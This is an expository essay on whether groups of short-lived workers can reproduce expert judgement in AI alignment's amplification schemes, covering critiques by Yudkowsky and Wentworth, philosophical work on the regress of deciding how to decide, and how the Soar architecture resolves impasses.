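A group can do without an expert's insight only if its workers can reach the same results some other way. Critics of amplification doubt that they can. Some think choosing an approach takes as much work as solving the problem. Others think the choice is quick for someone with the right knowledge, but that a worker with 15 minutes will never have that knowledge.

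### Ramanujan and the street of houses

Alex Zhu, who wrote a summary of Christiano's research agenda, raised the case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for answers that seemed to come from nowhere. Zhu accepts that a tree of workers could check Ramanujan's results, because later mathematicians have verified most of them in explicit steps, but questions whether explicit steps could have produced them. *Intuition*, an essay on whether groups can split up thinking, quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on the same worry. As Shah tells it, Ramanujan asked himself what the answer should be, decided it was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

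The story comes from a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Writing out the two sums gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

This is Pell's equation, a² − 2b² = 1, which mathematicians have long known how to solve using the continued fraction for the square root of 2, 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + ...)). Stopping this fraction at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and so on, and every second term, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The only one in the right range is 577/408, so there are 288 houses and x is 204.

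A reply to Zhu argued that there is nothing magical here. An experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation within a minute and would think of continued fractions at once, and Ramanujan had worked on them for years. Ramanujan's remark that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³) also drew on earlier work. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, pointed out that Ramanujan had written this fact down before he came to England.

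The reply makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it doesn't help the worker much. The algebra above is school algebra. The hard part is knowing that the equation is worth rearranging into that form, and people learn this by spending hundreds or thousands of hours on such equations.

*Intuition* describes abilities like this as primitives, meaning computations that the brain runs without showing its steps. A strong chess player has primitives that estimate how promising a position is, which is what a strategy question asks for. According to the essay, a group of workers can either get by with the primitives they have or build new ones, which usually takes long experience. The popular figure of 10,000 hours is probably not literally true, but it would amount to 40,000 turns of 15 minutes, and no worker would keep what the previous one had learned.

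Hiring experts as the workers helps because they already know their field's primitives. It helps least with a problem in a new field, which has no experts to hire. A trained model could still build up experience that no single worker has time to gain, as in Saunders's string search, but it needs completed searches to learn from.

### A function stored in one brain

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019), first posted in 2016, had already described an obstacle that clever questioning cannot overcome. Christiano imagines that his brain contains a random function f, which takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns a single 0 or 1. The only way to find the value of f for a given string is to read him the string, one digit per second, and ask.

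A worker with 15 minutes can hear at most 900 digits. The function has a definite value for a string of 901 digits, but no group of such workers can find it, however large the group. They could split the string in half and get an answer for each half, but those answers carry no information about the value for the whole string. Even a group that knew the value for every shorter string could only guess at random.

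Whether this matters depends on what the function contains. If it contains only random bits, any other random bits would work as well. If it contains details of what its owner values, Christiano thinks an AI system could manage for a while without them, by avoiding anything terrible and staying under human control until it learned more. It matters most if the function contains knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it may lose to one that has it.

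A scientist's sense of which hypothesis to pursue could be impossible to reproduce by dividing the work among several people. Christiano says in the discussion under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that using a scientist's training may require holding an entire hypothesis in mind. If so, showing the hypothesis to ten people a paragraph at a time wouldn't draw on that training at all.

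He replies that amplification should produce a good way of handling data and then get the data from the world, as the scientist did. It was never supposed to preserve what one person has learned about the world. So he would ask whether enough people who had never trained for the task could reach the same ability, given the same evidence.

This answer is good where there is plenty of evidence, but worse for choosing research directions. A group that loses a chess player's feel for positions can relearn it by playing a million games. A scientist's judgement, however, may rest on thirty years of watching projects succeed and fail, and the group can't quickly rerun those projects.

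The random function is also an extreme case. Real judgements about hypotheses have some structure, so opinions on the parts usually provide some information about the whole. A proposed drug that is toxic and hard to make is a poor prospect even if nobody has considered everything about it together. Only experiments can settle how much of an expert's overall judgement can be recovered from opinions on the parts.

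### Inventing a method nobody present understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the problem in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines clever workers who each know only arithmetic and live for one day, which is long enough to learn algebra, and asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

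This is a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, and the gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the error changes with each parameter. The Hessian is a table of how each slope changes with each parameter. It describes the curvature, which helps to decide how far to move, but for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing out the table. It needs only the product of the table H with a chosen direction v, and two gradients are enough to estimate that:

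Hv ≈ (gradient at θ + εv − gradient at θ) / ε

Here θ is the current list of parameters and ε is a small number. For example, the error x² + 3xy + 2y² has the gradient (2x + 3y, 3x + 4y), which is (5, 7) at the point (1, 1). Moving x to 1.1 changes the gradient to (5.2, 7.3). The difference is (0.2, 0.3), and dividing it by 0.1 gives (2, 3), the first column of the Hessian.

A worker who has just learned algebra can do this subtraction and division. But to propose the method, someone has to want the curvature, know that the full table is too big, and see that the next calculation needs only the product. Yudkowsky chose the example because no everyday metaphor for it is good enough to design with. Acceleration gives people some feel for a second derivative, but not enough to devise this method, and a person without calculus would be unlikely to come up with a better metaphor.

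A worker like this would also struggle to judge what looks promising. A worker shown a page about Hessian-free optimisation among twenty other pages of unfamiliar symbols has no reason to pick it. A group could still arrive at the method by following rules that amount to a program for a more capable mind, with each worker carrying out part of the program. Yudkowsky rules this out because, if nobody in the group understands the idea, nobody can tell whether the system is using it for good or ill.

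Christiano had posed much the same puzzle in *Capability amplification*, and he said it "sounds like a hard problem." A group whose members each live for one day and have never studied calculus has to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Individual members may never understand the theory, but together they have to explain it correctly.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about where the difficulty is. In the MIRI post, Christiano answers that they disagree about how far people can split cognitive work, and that the way to find out is to choose simple tasks on which their predictions differ and run the experiment. He didn't propose running the Hessian-free example, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

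When calculus came up again in the comments, he made the stronger claim that if people can formalise something, they can also spread it across many workers. Intuition about calculus lets a mathematician reach in a second a result that would be slow to derive from the formal rules, and amplification is good at replacing a fast process with a slow one.

That argument is convincing for using calculus, since a worker can apply the rule for differentiating a product without knowing what a derivative is. It is less convincing for inventing calculus, because nobody has written the rules down yet and the group has to find them among a vast number of useless ones. Christiano's fallback is to generate many proposals and evaluate them, which leads back to the worker with twenty pages of symbols. That worker can pass each page to others, who can test the method on small examples like the one above and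 report that it finds the curvature with little computation, but only if somebody thinks to test for that.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether more thinking would keep improving the group's choices. He described a network that plays Go slightly better when it runs for longer, up to some limit. Training a second network to imitate the result of a long run produces a faster player, but the procedure never checks whether either network's moves are winning. Past the limit, more rounds only make it choose the same moves faster. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected that people, even working in short turns, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

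Christiano predicted in the comments that good demonstrations of splitting such tasks would appear within one or two years. When someone checked after two years, they had not appeared. Christiano said he was happy with the progress on easier questions, mostly in physics, but acknowledged that it was much slower than he had hoped. He had changed his mind mainly about people and institutions, and less about whether the tasks could be split.

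### When the log fills the hour

Even a worker with all the right background has to find out what has happened so far. Another participant in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* distinguished searches whose state fits in a small space from those whose state doesn't. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as scheduling and blending, stores its whole state in one table of numbers, so a new worker can take the table, do one step and pass it on. Creative work in science and engineering may have no such compact record. A scientist might spend a week learning what others have tried, then have to hand over to a replacement who spends the next week doing the same.

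A small calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose each worker has an hour, reads the whole log, spends the remaining time on new work, and adds notes on that work to the log. Suppose also that the notes take no time to write and a tenth as long to read as the work took to do.

| Worker | Minutes reading the log | Minutes of new work | Total new work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 1.0 hours |
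| 5 | 21 | 39 | 4.1 hours |
| 10 | 37 | 23 | 6.5 hours |
| 20 | 52 | 8 | 8.8 hours |
| 30 | 57 | 3 | 9.6 hours |

The total never reaches ten hours, however many workers there are. In general, if each worker has time T and reading takes a fraction c of the time the work took, the total can't exceed T/c. Making the notes ten times shorter raises the limit to 100 hours. Giving each worker a 40-hour week, with the original notes, raises it to 400 hours.

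One commenter in the same discussion similarly thought that how long each worker has matters more than how many workers there are. Christiano had asked whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, would fail to match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter thought they could probably match it, because each might need only a day or two to catch up. But the commenter thought ten million scientists with 10 minutes each could not match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors", following rules without understanding them. Counting a week as 40 hours, the ten million would have over 40,000 times as much working time.

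A summary that always takes 20 minutes to read would remove the limit, because every worker would have 40 minutes left for new work. But somebody has to decide what the summary leaves out, and what matters may not be clear until later. Attempt 3 may have failed because of a false assumption that the worker on attempt 17 is about to repeat. If the summary records only that attempt 3 failed, that worker has no warning.

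Christiano proposes spreading the state over many workers, so that nobody has to read it all. One person could be responsible for one constraint on a theory and another for a second, while others reason about the theory that satisfies both. In the example of the log, the group could compare every pair of attempts. Thirty attempts make 435 pairs, and an hour is a reasonable amount of time for checking whether two attempts share an assumption. Nobody has to know in advance that attempts 3 and 17 are connected. If the connection involves three attempts, there are 4,060 combinations to check, which is more work but still possible.

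So workers can still answer the strategy question when the log is too long for any one of them, but answering it becomes a large job. The amount of work depends on how many attempts someone has to consider together. Christiano asked critics to name particular kinds of state that workers couldn't divide among themselves in this way.

A commenter on a later post gave an example from engineering jobs. Ten people designing a device had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best fix for a problem with the laser might be a different algorithm, and the best fix for a problem with a chip might be to notice that the customer needed something slightly different. The commenter thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project. Such connections are hard to find by comparing pairs of attempts, because the useful alternative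 may not be in the log.

### "The humans can just do X"

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to this style of defence. When a critic says that HCH, the idealised tree of people, will run into some problem, a defender answers that the humans can just do X. Another critic then raises a different problem, and the defender proposes a different X. Wentworth concludes that there must be a giant unstated list of things the humans have to do for the scheme to work, and that anyone who means to rely on the scheme needs the whole list in advance.

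Christiano's game of splitting any task an opponent names has this pattern, with Christiano supplying each X.

One defender agreed that there is an unstated list and said the scheme includes people for that reason, since anyone who could write down everything the people had to do wouldn't need them. The defender argued that because somebody has found an X for every problem so far, a hand-picked team with a couple of weeks and a tree of helpers would probably find one at least as good.

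Wentworth answers that if a group overlooks an important question, and nobody outside knows the question either, watching the group work won't reveal the gap. Adding helpers doesn't provide the missing feedback. He admits that one person's reasoning has the same problem, but people have to rely on their own reasoning, whereas splitting up the work adds new ways to miss things, such as through the wording of a question. In software companies, he says, a manager can explain the whole problem at length and the team may still solve the wrong one.

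This argument is strongest when nothing outside the group checks the answer. A proof checker doesn't supply a missing lemma, but it rejects a proof that lacks one, so the group at least learns that something is wrong. Wentworth himself said he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments.

In 2022 he made a broader case from experience, in a post that he called an uncharitable rant and didn't fully endorse on reflection. He argued that companies already show how badly people split up thinking. He expected a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than an owner who knows what the contract is for and a lawyer who knows the law could write together. Closing that gap would make a lot of money, and nobody has found a general way to do it.

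He also pointed to Ought's relay experiments with programming puzzles. A participant told him that the notes players left for each other were mostly useless. Players spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. This fits the log example well, but it is one participant's memory of experiments that produced few successes of any kind.

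Shah, who is more hopeful about splitting problems, had predicted much of this before anyone played. For one puzzle, he guessed that people with 10 minutes each would need over 250 hours in total, at least 50 times as long as he would need alone, and might never finish unless one of them could solve it directly. He would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Since a supporter and a critic both expected the result, it is only weak evidence for either view.

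Wei Dai challenged the comparison with companies. Economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to people wanting different things, as when employees exaggerate their contributions or departments compete for budgets. In HCH every worker has the same aim and labour is free. Dai, who is himself sceptical about HCH, asked why these advantages wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

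Wentworth answered that he had seen the same problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly did share a goal. It is hard to work out whose contribution made a project succeed or fail, even when everyone is honest. Bad ideas can also spread without bad intentions. A worker far down the tree might write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and if the message is persuasive enough, each level passes it on. A larger tree produces more of these messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top whether or not they are true.

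Shah added that a company has to train each new employee in its procedures, whereas a tree built from one AI model needs to learn them only once. The tree could therefore use far more elaborate rules for recording failures and choosing what to try. Wentworth accepted this point and said that if the scheme depended on such rules, testing them on people should be a high priority. Ought's players had little chance to develop any, so their results are better evidence about untrained groups than about the method at its best.

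### Hard questions and missing knowledge

These arguments support two different claims. One is that a strategy question is as hard as the problem, so nobody can answer it without doing most of the work of solving the problem. The other is that the question is easy for someone with the right knowledge, but the worker doesn't have that knowledge.

The street puzzle is a clear case of missing knowledge. Someone who knows Pell's equation can choose the method in a minute and then spend longer on the calculation, but someone who doesn't may never find the method. The random function is also a case of missing knowledge, since its owner can answer as soon as the last digit arrives. Hessian-free optimisation is probably another, because a student with a few years of mathematics can see the point of it in an afternoon, although seeing the point of a method is easier than inventing it.

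The log is a mixed case because it contains all the knowledge, but the worker can't absorb it within the hour, and bringing the relevant parts together may take the group longer than the next attempt would. Wentworth's argument about the unstated list comes closest to the claim that the questions are as hard as the problem. He thinks working out how to organise the workers, check them and keep their reasoning sound is about as difficult as the alignment problem they are supposed to solve. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano similarly allows that amplification may turn out to be a restatement of the original problem. People also dispute whether asking workers how to choose a strategy only starts an endless chain of questions.

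The difference matters because missing knowledge can be supplied. An expert can write a guide, or a model trained on thousands of finished searches can give the worker an estimate. A simple test is to provide that help and see whether the worker can then choose well in 15 minutes. If only the solution itself helps, the strategy question was as hard as the original problem.

Learning time can make it unclear whether a strategy question reduces the difficulty or only moves it up a level. Learning to recognise Pell's equation may take 1,000 hours, which is only six minutes per problem for someone who will use the skill on 10,000 problems. If the knowledge is useful for only one problem, all 1,000 hours count towards that problem, and the strategy question accounts for most of the work even though answering it takes a minute.

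## Does the chain of strategy questions ever end?

A worker who can answer a strategy question in a minute still has to decide which question to ask, and that decision needs a strategy too. If the regress objection is right, a group that has to plan everything first will never start any work.

### The objection in four premises

Arguments of this kind share a form, which Wieland (2010), in *Proto-Regress Argument Schemas*, sets out step by step. A starting case and a few general claims generate an endless series, the series contradicts something else that people accept, and so at least one of the claims must be false. For strategy questions, the claims are:

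1. People sometimes solve problems intelligently.
2. To solve any problem intelligently, a person must first choose a strategy for it, and choose it intelligently.
3. Choosing a strategy is itself a problem.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of tasks in which each has to wait for the next.

The first premise is plainly true, and the third is true of any difficult choice. The fourth is less secure. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, points out that infinitely many stages of reasoning could fit into a finite time if they got shorter quickly enough, as half a minute, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one minute. But a worker needs at least a few seconds to read a message, and if every task waits for another, none can start.

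That leaves the second premise, which Gilbert Ryle attacked in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then obeying it, because people can consider rules well or badly. Someone about to rescue a drowning man has to think of a relevant principle rather than a recipe, and if each such choice takes an earlier act of intelligent planning, the rescue never starts. Knowing the right rule isn't enough, because a soldier can accept everything in Clausewitz's book on strategy and still be a poor general.

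Ryle concluded that intelligence lies in how people do something, whether or not they planned it first. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each foothold, corrects mistakes and repeats what works. People also reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of reasoning. Ryle allowed that planning often helps but denied that every intelligent act needs a plan before it, so the chain of strategy questions can end.

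Some critics thought nobody had ever held the view Ryle attacked. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, answers that the philosophers G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing held something very close to it. Kremer also describes another reply to Ryle, which began with Ian Gallie in 1948. On this reply, every intelligent practical act may depend on intelligent thinking, but that thinking need not depend on further intelligent thinking. Jerry Fodor and later Jason Stanley argued that the chain ends in automatic mechanisms that are not intelligent.

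So Ryle and these critics agree that the second premise is false as stated, but disagree about whether the explanation ends with a skill or a mechanism. Meta-execution doesn't depend on the premise either, because a person still makes each elementary choice unaided.

### When thinking has a price

Ryle's answer does not solve a version of the problem in decision theory, which assumes that people choose the best option available. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed in 1967 that this seems to require someone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. The theory could instead account for the resources that thinking uses and assume that people choose the best way to decide. But if choosing the best action is too hard, choosing the best way to decide may be too hard as well.

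*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could pick a sum, first pick a method for deciding on the sum, or first think about how to pick a method. Each enlarged problem seems to describe the person's situation better than the one before. Philosophers disagree about what exactly is wrong with this regress. Smith (1991) gave *Deciding How to Decide* the subtitle "Is There a Regress Problem?"

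Mongin argues that a regress is not a problem merely because it is endless. Game theorists often assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, know that the others know that, and so on. This assumption causes no difficulty because nobody has to work through the list. He calls a regress of decisions harmless if, from some level on, every further level yields the same recommendation. His argument fairly corrects Ryle's claim that an infinite regress reduces a theory to absurdity, but it doesn't solve the problem with the second premise, which requires people to carry out the steps in order.

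Some regresses never settle on a policy. Mongin gives an example, simplified from a model he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988, in which a firm's best decision depends on the wage. Suppose the firm should hire ten people when the wage is low and six when it is high. It pays programmers to work this out, and a rule with two possible answers costs more than a rule with one. When the wage is low, "always hire ten" gives the same result for less money, and when the wage is high, so does "always hire six". But a policy of choosing between those two rules according to the wage also has two possible answers, so a cheaper policy replaces it at the next level, and the same happens at every level after that.

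The firm can't really save money this way. To know that "always hire ten" is the right cheap rule, somebody has to do the calculation that the rule was supposed to avoid, and the cost of that calculation appears only one level up. This is a precise example of difficulty moving up a level without shrinking, but a rather special one. If all rules that always give the same answer cost the same, the firm hires the same number of people at every level, and only the rule keeps changing. Mongin notes that the regress would change completely if the wage didn't affect the costs at every level at once.

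### What Lipman proved

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) found conditions under which the chain closes. He imagines a person who can take $100 or accept a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person can see the number, and so has all the information that determines the answer, but doesn't know whether it is prime.

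There is therefore another option, which is to test the number. The person may not know how long the test will take or whether a calculator can do it, and could buy a book of algorithms to find out. Each new option brings new uncertainty, and each new uncertainty brings new ways of reducing it. Write U(O) for the person's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(U) for all the options available once every way of reducing that uncertainty counts as an option too. The chain closes if there is a set for which

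O = D(U(O))

This is a fixed point, a set that already includes every way of thinking further about what is in it.

Adding levels 0, 1, 2 and so on without end may not produce a complete set. A plan could use a calculation from level 0, then one from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on through every level. Such a plan belongs to no single level, so it is still missing after all of them are added. Lipman adds it at a new level above all the finite ones and continues from there, using the mathematics of infinite numbers. He proves that the set eventually stops growing.

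The proof needs two main assumptions. The first is that adding options does not change how the person sees the existing ones. The second is that there is a limit on how many separate aspects of the uncertainty one calculation can reveal, since otherwise there would always be more possible calculations than the description of the uncertainty could cover. This limit can be infinite, so the assumption rules out very little. The finite levels are enough under the stricter assumptions that each calculation has finitely many possible results and reveals finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and that the number of steps has a finite limit. A group of workers with a fixed budget and a maximum reply length plausibly meets these conditions.

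In Lipman's model, the economist works through these levels to describe the person's situation completely, and the person simply picks whatever looks best. That may be a bad choice because, as Lipman says, the person's perception "may be seriously flawed". Someone who wrongly believes that no calculator can test a 500-digit number will take the $100 or gamble blindly, and the theorem applies to that person as well as to a number theorist. The proof also shows only that a fixed point exists, not how to construct one, and Lipman leaves open where people's first impressions of their options come from.

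Trammell (2021) reached a related result about people who are unsure which principle of choice to follow and unsure how to handle that uncertainty. Under certain conditions, their judgements at successive levels of uncertainty converge to a definite value for each act in any finite set, though convergence does not guarantee that these values are correct.

Thorstad objects that infinite hierarchies differ greatly from the problems that people with limited time face. Each further level takes more effort to think about and soon brings less benefit. He thinks that people face only the first few levels and that each is an ordinary problem with its own best answer.

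### Four ways to stop

The benefit can run out quickly. In a small example, a task takes 60 minutes if the worker starts at once. Spending five minutes choosing an approach saves 30 minutes of work. Spending another five minutes deciding how to compare approaches saves 8 more, and spending five minutes deciding how to make that decision saves only 2.

| Levels of planning | Minutes of planning | Minutes of work | Total |
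|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 3 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Two levels are best. If further levels save less than five minutes each, every one of them makes the total worse.

**A fixed default** can end the chain. The worker could always plan once and then start, which takes 35 minutes, only three more than the best total. Soar's default rules, which apply when the system has no better knowledge, end the chain in a similar way. Defaults take little effort to follow, but somebody has to choose them. The social theorist Jon Elster proposed that people stop deliberating at some level and take an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that acting without deliberation doesn't guarantee a good enough result. Someone who books the first hotel room under $150 and within five miles has to get those limits from somewhere, and could deliberate about them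 too.

**A budget that runs out**, the method Meta-execution uses, ends every chain whatever the workers do, but not necessarily at a sensible point. A worker with ten minutes for planning would finish the example in 32 minutes. A worker with an hour for planning who spent it all on twelve levels, the last nine of which saved nothing, would take 80 minutes, longer than with no planning.

**The worker could stop at the first level that takes more time than it saves.** In the example, this rule stops after two levels, but the worker has to know the savings in advance. If estimating them takes two minutes per level, checking all three levels adds six minutes. The total rises to 38 minutes, so the crude default of planning once does better. The rule can also stop too early. If the three levels saved 30, 2 and 20 minutes, the worker would stop after the first and finish in 35 minutes, although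 using all three would bring the total down to 23.

**A learned response.** A worker who recognises the type of problem may start at once on the approach that two levels of planning would have led to, and finish in 22 minutes. Ryle gives the example of a boy who at first recites the rules of chess to himself and later just makes legal moves, perhaps after forgetting how to state the rules. Thorstad draws on research suggesting that people often control their thinking similarly, through feelings that arise as they think, without analysing their methods. A learned response is quick but hard to pass on in written notes.

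In practice these methods depend on each other. A budget needs a size, and estimates of how much effort planning will save must come from a habit or a default if making them is to take less effort than the planning itself.

### A chain can end in a bad answer

Any of the four methods defeats the regress objection, but none answers the separate objection that choosing a strategy is as hard as solving the problem. A worker who always tries the first approach on the list avoids the regress but may never solve anything. Mongin makes a similar point about firms that calculate up to some level and then follow a fixed routine. Their regress converges, but the routine may be "grossly inefficient".

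Stopping at a sensible point doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. He argues that they may have been reasonable to trust a quick method, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort. If so, their decision to stop thinking was good even though their answer was wrong. Thorstad therefore wants to judge the answer, the method and the choice of method separately.

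On an intermediate view, the chain ends because a worker eventually acts on something already known, such as a fact, a habit or a rule of thumb, so the method is about as good as that knowledge. In the puzzle about the street of houses, a worker who recognises Pell's equation has the answer within minutes. Another worker, who knows only how to try each possible number of houses from 50 upwards, reaches 288 on the 239th attempt. At a minute per attempt, that takes one worker about four hours, or 16 workers about 15 minutes each. Neither worker has to plan how to plan, and the difference comes entirely from what they knew when they stopped planning. Asking the second worker more strategy questions will help only if someone in the group knows something useful about choosing methods.

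A group can still discover something new, as the second worker did by finding an answer that nobody in the group knew. Lipman's gambler could also learn whether the number is prime by testing it. The knowledge at the end of the chain has to include something to try and a way to recognise success, which in the street problem is checking whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square. The results can then guide the next choice, as the mountaineer's footholds do.

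The intermediate view is least encouraging about problems unlike any people have solved before, because good defaults, good habits and estimates of what another round of planning would save all come from earlier problems. A budget works on any problem, but it only determines when to stop.

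## How Soar and earlier rule-based systems decided what to do next

In the 1970s, AI researchers began to turn some of the habits and defaults that people use to end a chain of strategy questions into rules for a program to follow.

MYCIN, a medical program of that period, diagnosed bacterial infections using if-then rules. To answer a question, such as which organism was causing an infection, it ran every relevant rule. This was still practical in June 1978, when no question had more than about 50 such rules, but it would become too slow as the collection grew. The remedy was the meta-rule, a rule about which other rules to use. *Meta-Rules* (Davis, 1980) describes a strategy as a way of controlling which rules a program runs once the usual ways of selecting them stop working.

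Suppose a program has 30 rules about common organisms and 20 about rare ones. A meta-rule could be "if the patient's immune system is weak, run the rules about rare organisms first". This meta-rule contains no facts about any organism. It is control knowledge, meaning knowledge of which step to choose rather than how to carry it out. *Meta-Level Knowledge*, which describes a program for explaining and extending systems like MYCIN, lists meta-rules separately from knowledge about the form and content of the ordinary rules. A person can then change the strategy without changing the medical rules.

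But a meta-rule helps only if somebody has written one that fits the situation. Soar, an AI system that dates from 1982, can also proceed without one.

### States, operators and preferences

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and procedures on which people build programs for particular tasks. *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) describes a version that treats every task as a search. A state describes the current situation, and an operator is an action that turns one state into another. In the eight-puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty square. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and each operator slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square. The states and operators for a task make up its problem space.

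Allen Newell had been working with this idea for three decades. He, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which in August 1956 produced the first machine proof of a theorem (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992). It used rules of thumb to choose among the operators at each state, but everything in it was specific to logic, whereas Soar was meant to handle any task.

Each decision in Soar has two phases. In the first, every rule that matches the current situation fires, and the results may cause more rules to fire, until there is nothing left to add. Some of these rules create preferences, which rate the candidates for the next step, called operators. A preference can mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or as better than, worse than or equal to another. In the eight-puzzle, one rule might mark any move that puts a tile where it belongs as best,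 and another might mark any move that undoes the previous one as worst.

Then a fixed procedure combines the preferences. It removes rejected operators and those ranked below another candidate. If one operator remains, Soar selects it. If several remain and they are rated equal, Soar picks one at random. The procedure contains no knowledge of the task, so a programmer can add a piece of strategy as a single rule without rewriting the others.

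Later versions of Soar also have numeric preferences, which work much like the value estimates that Saunders proposed for searching strings. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes them as estimates of future reward that Soar adjusts as rewards arrive. They affect a choice only when the other preferences don't settle it.

### When the preferences don't settle it

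An impasse is a point where the system's knowledge does not determine the next step. The 1987 version had four types. Soar's current manual also lists four, but divides them differently:

| Type in 1987 | Type now | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Tie | Several operators remain and nothing ranks them |
| Conflict | Conflict | The preferences contradict each other, for example by rating A above B and B above A |
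| Rejection | No-change | The preferences have ruled out every candidate |
| No-change | No-change | No rule proposes an operator, or no rule carries out the one selected |
| None | Constraint failure | Two operators are both compulsory, or one is both compulsory and forbidden |

The 1987 version could also reach an impasse when choosing a state or a problem space, whereas the current one chooses only operators.

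At each impasse, Soar creates a substate (called a subgoal in the early papers), a separate workspace for resolving the impasse. The substate has a link to the situation above it, so Soar can examine what went wrong. Soar proposes operators in the substate, rates them with preferences and selects one, just as it does on the original task. If it reaches another impasse there, it creates another substate below. Once a substate produces a preference that settles the choice above, Soar removes the substate and keeps only its results.

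Soar can use the same decision procedure at every level because the procedure needs only a set of candidates and some preferences among them. The candidates can be moves in a puzzle or ways of comparing moves. Soar therefore needs no separate planner for strategy questions, unlike some other architectures, which have special modules for reasoning about their own reasoning.

A substate can also disappear because the question no longer matters. In Laird's example, a robot building a tower is trying to choose among several blocks when a person takes all but one away. The robot then drops the comparison and moves the remaining block.

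Soar creates a substate only when its rules fail to determine what to do next, whereas meta-execution consults the group before every step. On a routine task with good rules, Soar may need no substates.

### A tie in the eight-puzzle

Laird and colleagues use this position as an example, with the underscore marking the empty space:

```
Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
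```

There are three possible moves, which are to slide the 6 down, the 7 right or the 5 left. Suppose no rule ranks them. Soar then proceeds as follows:

1. It detects a tie and creates a substate. There it selects a built-in problem space called "selection", whose one operator evaluates a candidate. Soar makes three copies of this operator, one for each move.
2. The three copies could now tie with each other, which would need another substate, and so on. A built-in rule prevents this by marking them as equal, so Soar picks one at random. Suppose it picks the copy that evaluates moving the 6.
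3. No rule gives the value of that move directly, so there is a second impasse and a second substate.
4. In the second substate, Soar sets up the original board and tries the move. A rule supplied for this puzzle gives 1 point if the moved tile arrives where it belongs, −1 if it leaves the place where it belongs, and 0 otherwise. The 6 belongs in the middle of the bottom row, so the move gets 1 point.
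5. The second substate disappears, and Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way. Both the 7 and the 5 are already in the right place, so moving either gets −1.
6. Further rules turn the points into preferences. Moving the 6 is better than either of the other moves, which are equal to each other. This breaks the tie, the first substate disappears, and Soar makes the move on the original board.

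The next choice shows a weakness in the scoring. Soar can now slide the 8 down, the 1 right or the 4 left, or put the 6 back. The first two moves get 0 points each and the others get −1, so Soar chooses at random between the 8 and the 1. The puzzle can be solved in four more moves, but only if the 8 goes first. A measure of how far each tile is from its place would rank the 8 first, because sliding the 8 brings it closer to its place and sliding the 1 takes it further away. The substate made the strategy question small enough for Soar to answer, but the quality of the answer depended on the measure somebody had supplied.

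Without any such measure, the strategy question may be as hard as the original problem. If Soar can recognise the goal but cannot rate any earlier position, it keeps trying moves in deeper and deeper substates until one reaches the goal. It therefore learns which move to make first by solving the puzzle.

Soar's rules determine which search method it uses, and nobody had to program either method as a whole. It can do hill climbing, which means trying each move and taking the one with the highest score, or depth-first search, which means exploring one line of moves to its end before going back. If it also has a rule that an opponent makes every second move, it searches as a simple chess program would.

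### Fifty-two rules for having no idea

The 1987 system came with 52 default rules for handling an impasse when no rule for the task applies. Without them, or task knowledge that served the same purpose, Soar could keep creating substates forever. *A Preliminary Analysis of the Soar Architecture as a Basis for General Intelligence* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1989) calls this a "bottomless pit". By then Soar had 55 default rules, 33 of which set up the lookahead it uses to resolve ties.

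If lookahead produces no useful ratings, the defaults mark all the tied candidates as worst, according to Laird's *Soar User's Manual* (1986). Since the candidates are then ranked equally, Soar picks one at random. If preferences conflict and Soar cannot resolve them, the defaults reject the conflicting candidates so that Soar can try something else.

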